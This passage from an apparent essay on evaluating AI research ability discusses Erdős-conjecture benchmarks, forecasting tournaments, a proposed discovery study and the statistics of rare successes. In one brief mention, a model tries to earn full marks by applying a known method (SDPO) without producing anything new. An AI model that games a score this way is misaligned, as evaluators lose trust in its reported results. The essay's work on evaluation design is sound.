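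The 68 Erdős conjectures that Bloom selected cover more kinds of mathematics because models answer with a proof in Lean, but this means that a model must also formalise its argument. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to rebuild a deep result that the Lean library lacked. A model with a correct proof could easily reach its spending limit before finishing such a translation.

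By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, according to its running tally. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. GPT-6 Astra's official score was 3%, which gives a very different impression of what AI can do in mathematics. The tally includes everyone's attempts at any cost, while the score covers one attempt by one model for at most $300.

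Even the official score depended on the budget. Epoch at first calculated GPT-6 Astra's spending using an older model's prices, so failed attempts cost about $550 each instead of $300. With the larger budget, the model solved a third conjecture for $405, but Epoch excluded that solution from the score.

### Questions about the future

Forecasting questions avoid most contamination, because nobody knows the answers when the models reply. In the spring 2026 tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus compared the team of professionals with the ten best bots.

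Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasters can only be judged against one another, since even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are easy.

The choice of opponents affects such results as much as the choice of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which puts it in the bottom half of that group.

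A forecaster can also look skilled by copying the market price. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared models with people with exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters because, even if all 527 were exactly as good as the market, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would pick out about 26 of them as better.

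Human help and budgets are harder to control in a tournament, because developers build the bots and choose how much to spend. After the autumn 2025 round, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that when everyone uses a leading model, the software around the model makes a much larger difference. *FutureEval* therefore also has a leaderboard on which every model gets the same fixed prompt. Grading takes almost no work, since the organisers only have to wait and see what happened.

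A model can forecast well without discovering anything, because people write the questions and a correct forecast of Tesla's deliveries doesn't explain anything new. The method would be more relevant to science if the questions were about experiments. A laboratory could register 200 planned experiments, collect forecasts from models and scientists, and then run every experiment, including those that everyone expected to fail. This would measure judgement about which ideas are true without the risk that a model had read the results, but it wouldn't test whether models can think of the experiments.

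### A study that combines these designs

No study has measured how reliably models make discoveries across several fields. The design below combines the tests already described, with some additions.

An independent panel would start with a large pool of problems, rate the importance of each and write down what would count as a solution. It would then draw the test problems at random, because a lab's success rate depends heavily on which problems it tries, and allow no changes to the list. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% of problems OpenAI's model solved in October with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. If a problem later turned out to be faulty, the panel would report it separately instead of quietly removing it.

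Some of the problems should come from researchers who have solved them but not published the solutions, as in First Proof. The organisers would then know that a solution exists, so they could attribute any failure on these problems to the model. The open problems would show whether models can discover something nobody knows yet.

The organisers would enter every attempt and its budget in a public register before the attempt began, and would keep the entry even if the attempt crashed. They would make at least five attempts at each problem and report how many problems the model solved once and how many it solved every time. They should also compare the solutions. GPT-6 Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture in all six attempts, but on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom counted only three distinct arguments.

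To separate the model's contribution from its users', the organisers would randomly assign each problem to a model working alone, an expert with the model, or an expert without it, and log every prompt and correction. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs, and Leech and colleagues note that the accounts of the model's attempts at those ten are compressed summaries. Experts should agree to accept any of the three assignments before they see the problems, because some would refuse to work without AI, as in METR's trial.

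Each attempt would have to end with either a claimed result and a stated confidence, or a report that no result was found. The test would also need a separate score for false claims. Suppose Models A and B each make 20 real discoveries in 1,000 attempts, but A claims 40 results and B claims 200. Both have a discovery rate of 2%, but if an expert needs one day to check each claim, checking takes two days per discovery for A and ten for B.

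People who hadn't run the model would then search for earlier versions of each result, using several search tools and asking specialists. They would grade novelty separately from performance, as *InnoGym* did in an earlier benchmark of 18 tasks. Otherwise a model could get a full score by applying a known method well, as GPT-6 Astra tried to do with SDPO.

Expert graders would see human and AI solutions in the same format, without knowing which were which, and would have the code and data. Grading would be the most labor-intensive part. For an earlier round of First Proof, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, for a total of 78 to 117 reviews. Checking proofs in Lean wherever possible would let the referees concentrate on novelty and importance.

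Finally, another team would repeat a sample of the successful experiments, chosen by someone other than the original organisers. For computer experiments, this can just mean rerunning the code with new random numbers. That check would probably have exposed the lucky runs in InnovationEval within a day or two.

### How many attempts it would take

Discoveries are rare, so a small study can't measure their rate precisely. If a model succeeds in two of 100 independent attempts, its measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7% (the 95% confidence interval). The table shows how the interval narrows with more attempts, and what the computing would cost at $300 an attempt.

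| Attempts | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 2 | 0.4% to 10% | $20,400 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7% | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% to 3.1% | $300,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.7% to 2.3% | $3 million |

The top row has the same numbers as GPT-6 Astra's official result on the Erdős conjectures. The other four models solved none of the 68, but by the 3/n rule their true success rates could be as high as 4.4%. If two equally good models solved two conjectures between them, one model would have solved both about half the time. The official scores alone are therefore weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra was better than the rest.

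The case is stronger because GPT-6 Astra solved both conjectures on every attempt, as described earlier. Its solutions therefore weren't luck, and a model equally able to solve these conjectures would probably have solved at least one.

Repetition adds much less to the estimate of the overall rate, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a study makes five attempts at each of 200 problems, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same problem. The formula given earlier for related tasks implies that these 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 333 independent ones, so a measured rate of 2% has an interval of about 0.8% to 4%. The correlation for GPT-6 Astra seems higher, since it nearly always solved two conjectures and never solved most of the others. A study with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on more problems,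 with just enough repetition to show how consistent the model is.

Comparing models takes even more attempts. Researchers would need about 1,100 independent attempts by each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 2% of the time from one that succeeds 4% of the time. Giving both models the same problems would reduce that number somewhat. A company could afford the computing, but in experimental fields each attempt might need months of laboratory work, so a study there would have to use easier problems with higher success rates or accept a wide uncertainty interval.

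### Importance may take years to appear

The most serious objection to this design is that nobody can grade the importance of a discovery when it is made. Referees could confirm that a result is correct and new, but the academy that rejected Galois's work would presumably have rated its importance low too. A study that reports within a year would favour results whose value is immediately obvious.

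Rating the problems in advance prevents graders from calling a problem trivial after a model solves it, but the ratings would still be opinions. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom says that mathematicians' tastes differ widely, even among the three members of the board. Advance ratings also can't cover questions that the model comes up with. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. The study should therefore let models choose their own questions in some attempts, even though these would be the hardest to grade.

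To check how far to trust their graders, the organisers could ask specialists to rate little-known results from ten years ago, without names or dates. They would then compare the ratings with how much other researchers later used each result. If the two were only weakly related, the graders' opinions of new results would deserve little weight. Specialists would recognise some of the old results, which would have to be left out.

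The organisers could also return to the discoveries after two, five and ten years and count how often independent researchers had built on them. They would have to read the later papers instead of counting citations, because models can now produce papers, and therefore citations, very easily. The models in the study would be obsolete by then, so the later counts would come too late to help anyone choose between them. The counts would mainly be useful for showing which early ratings had been right, so that the next study could use better ratings.
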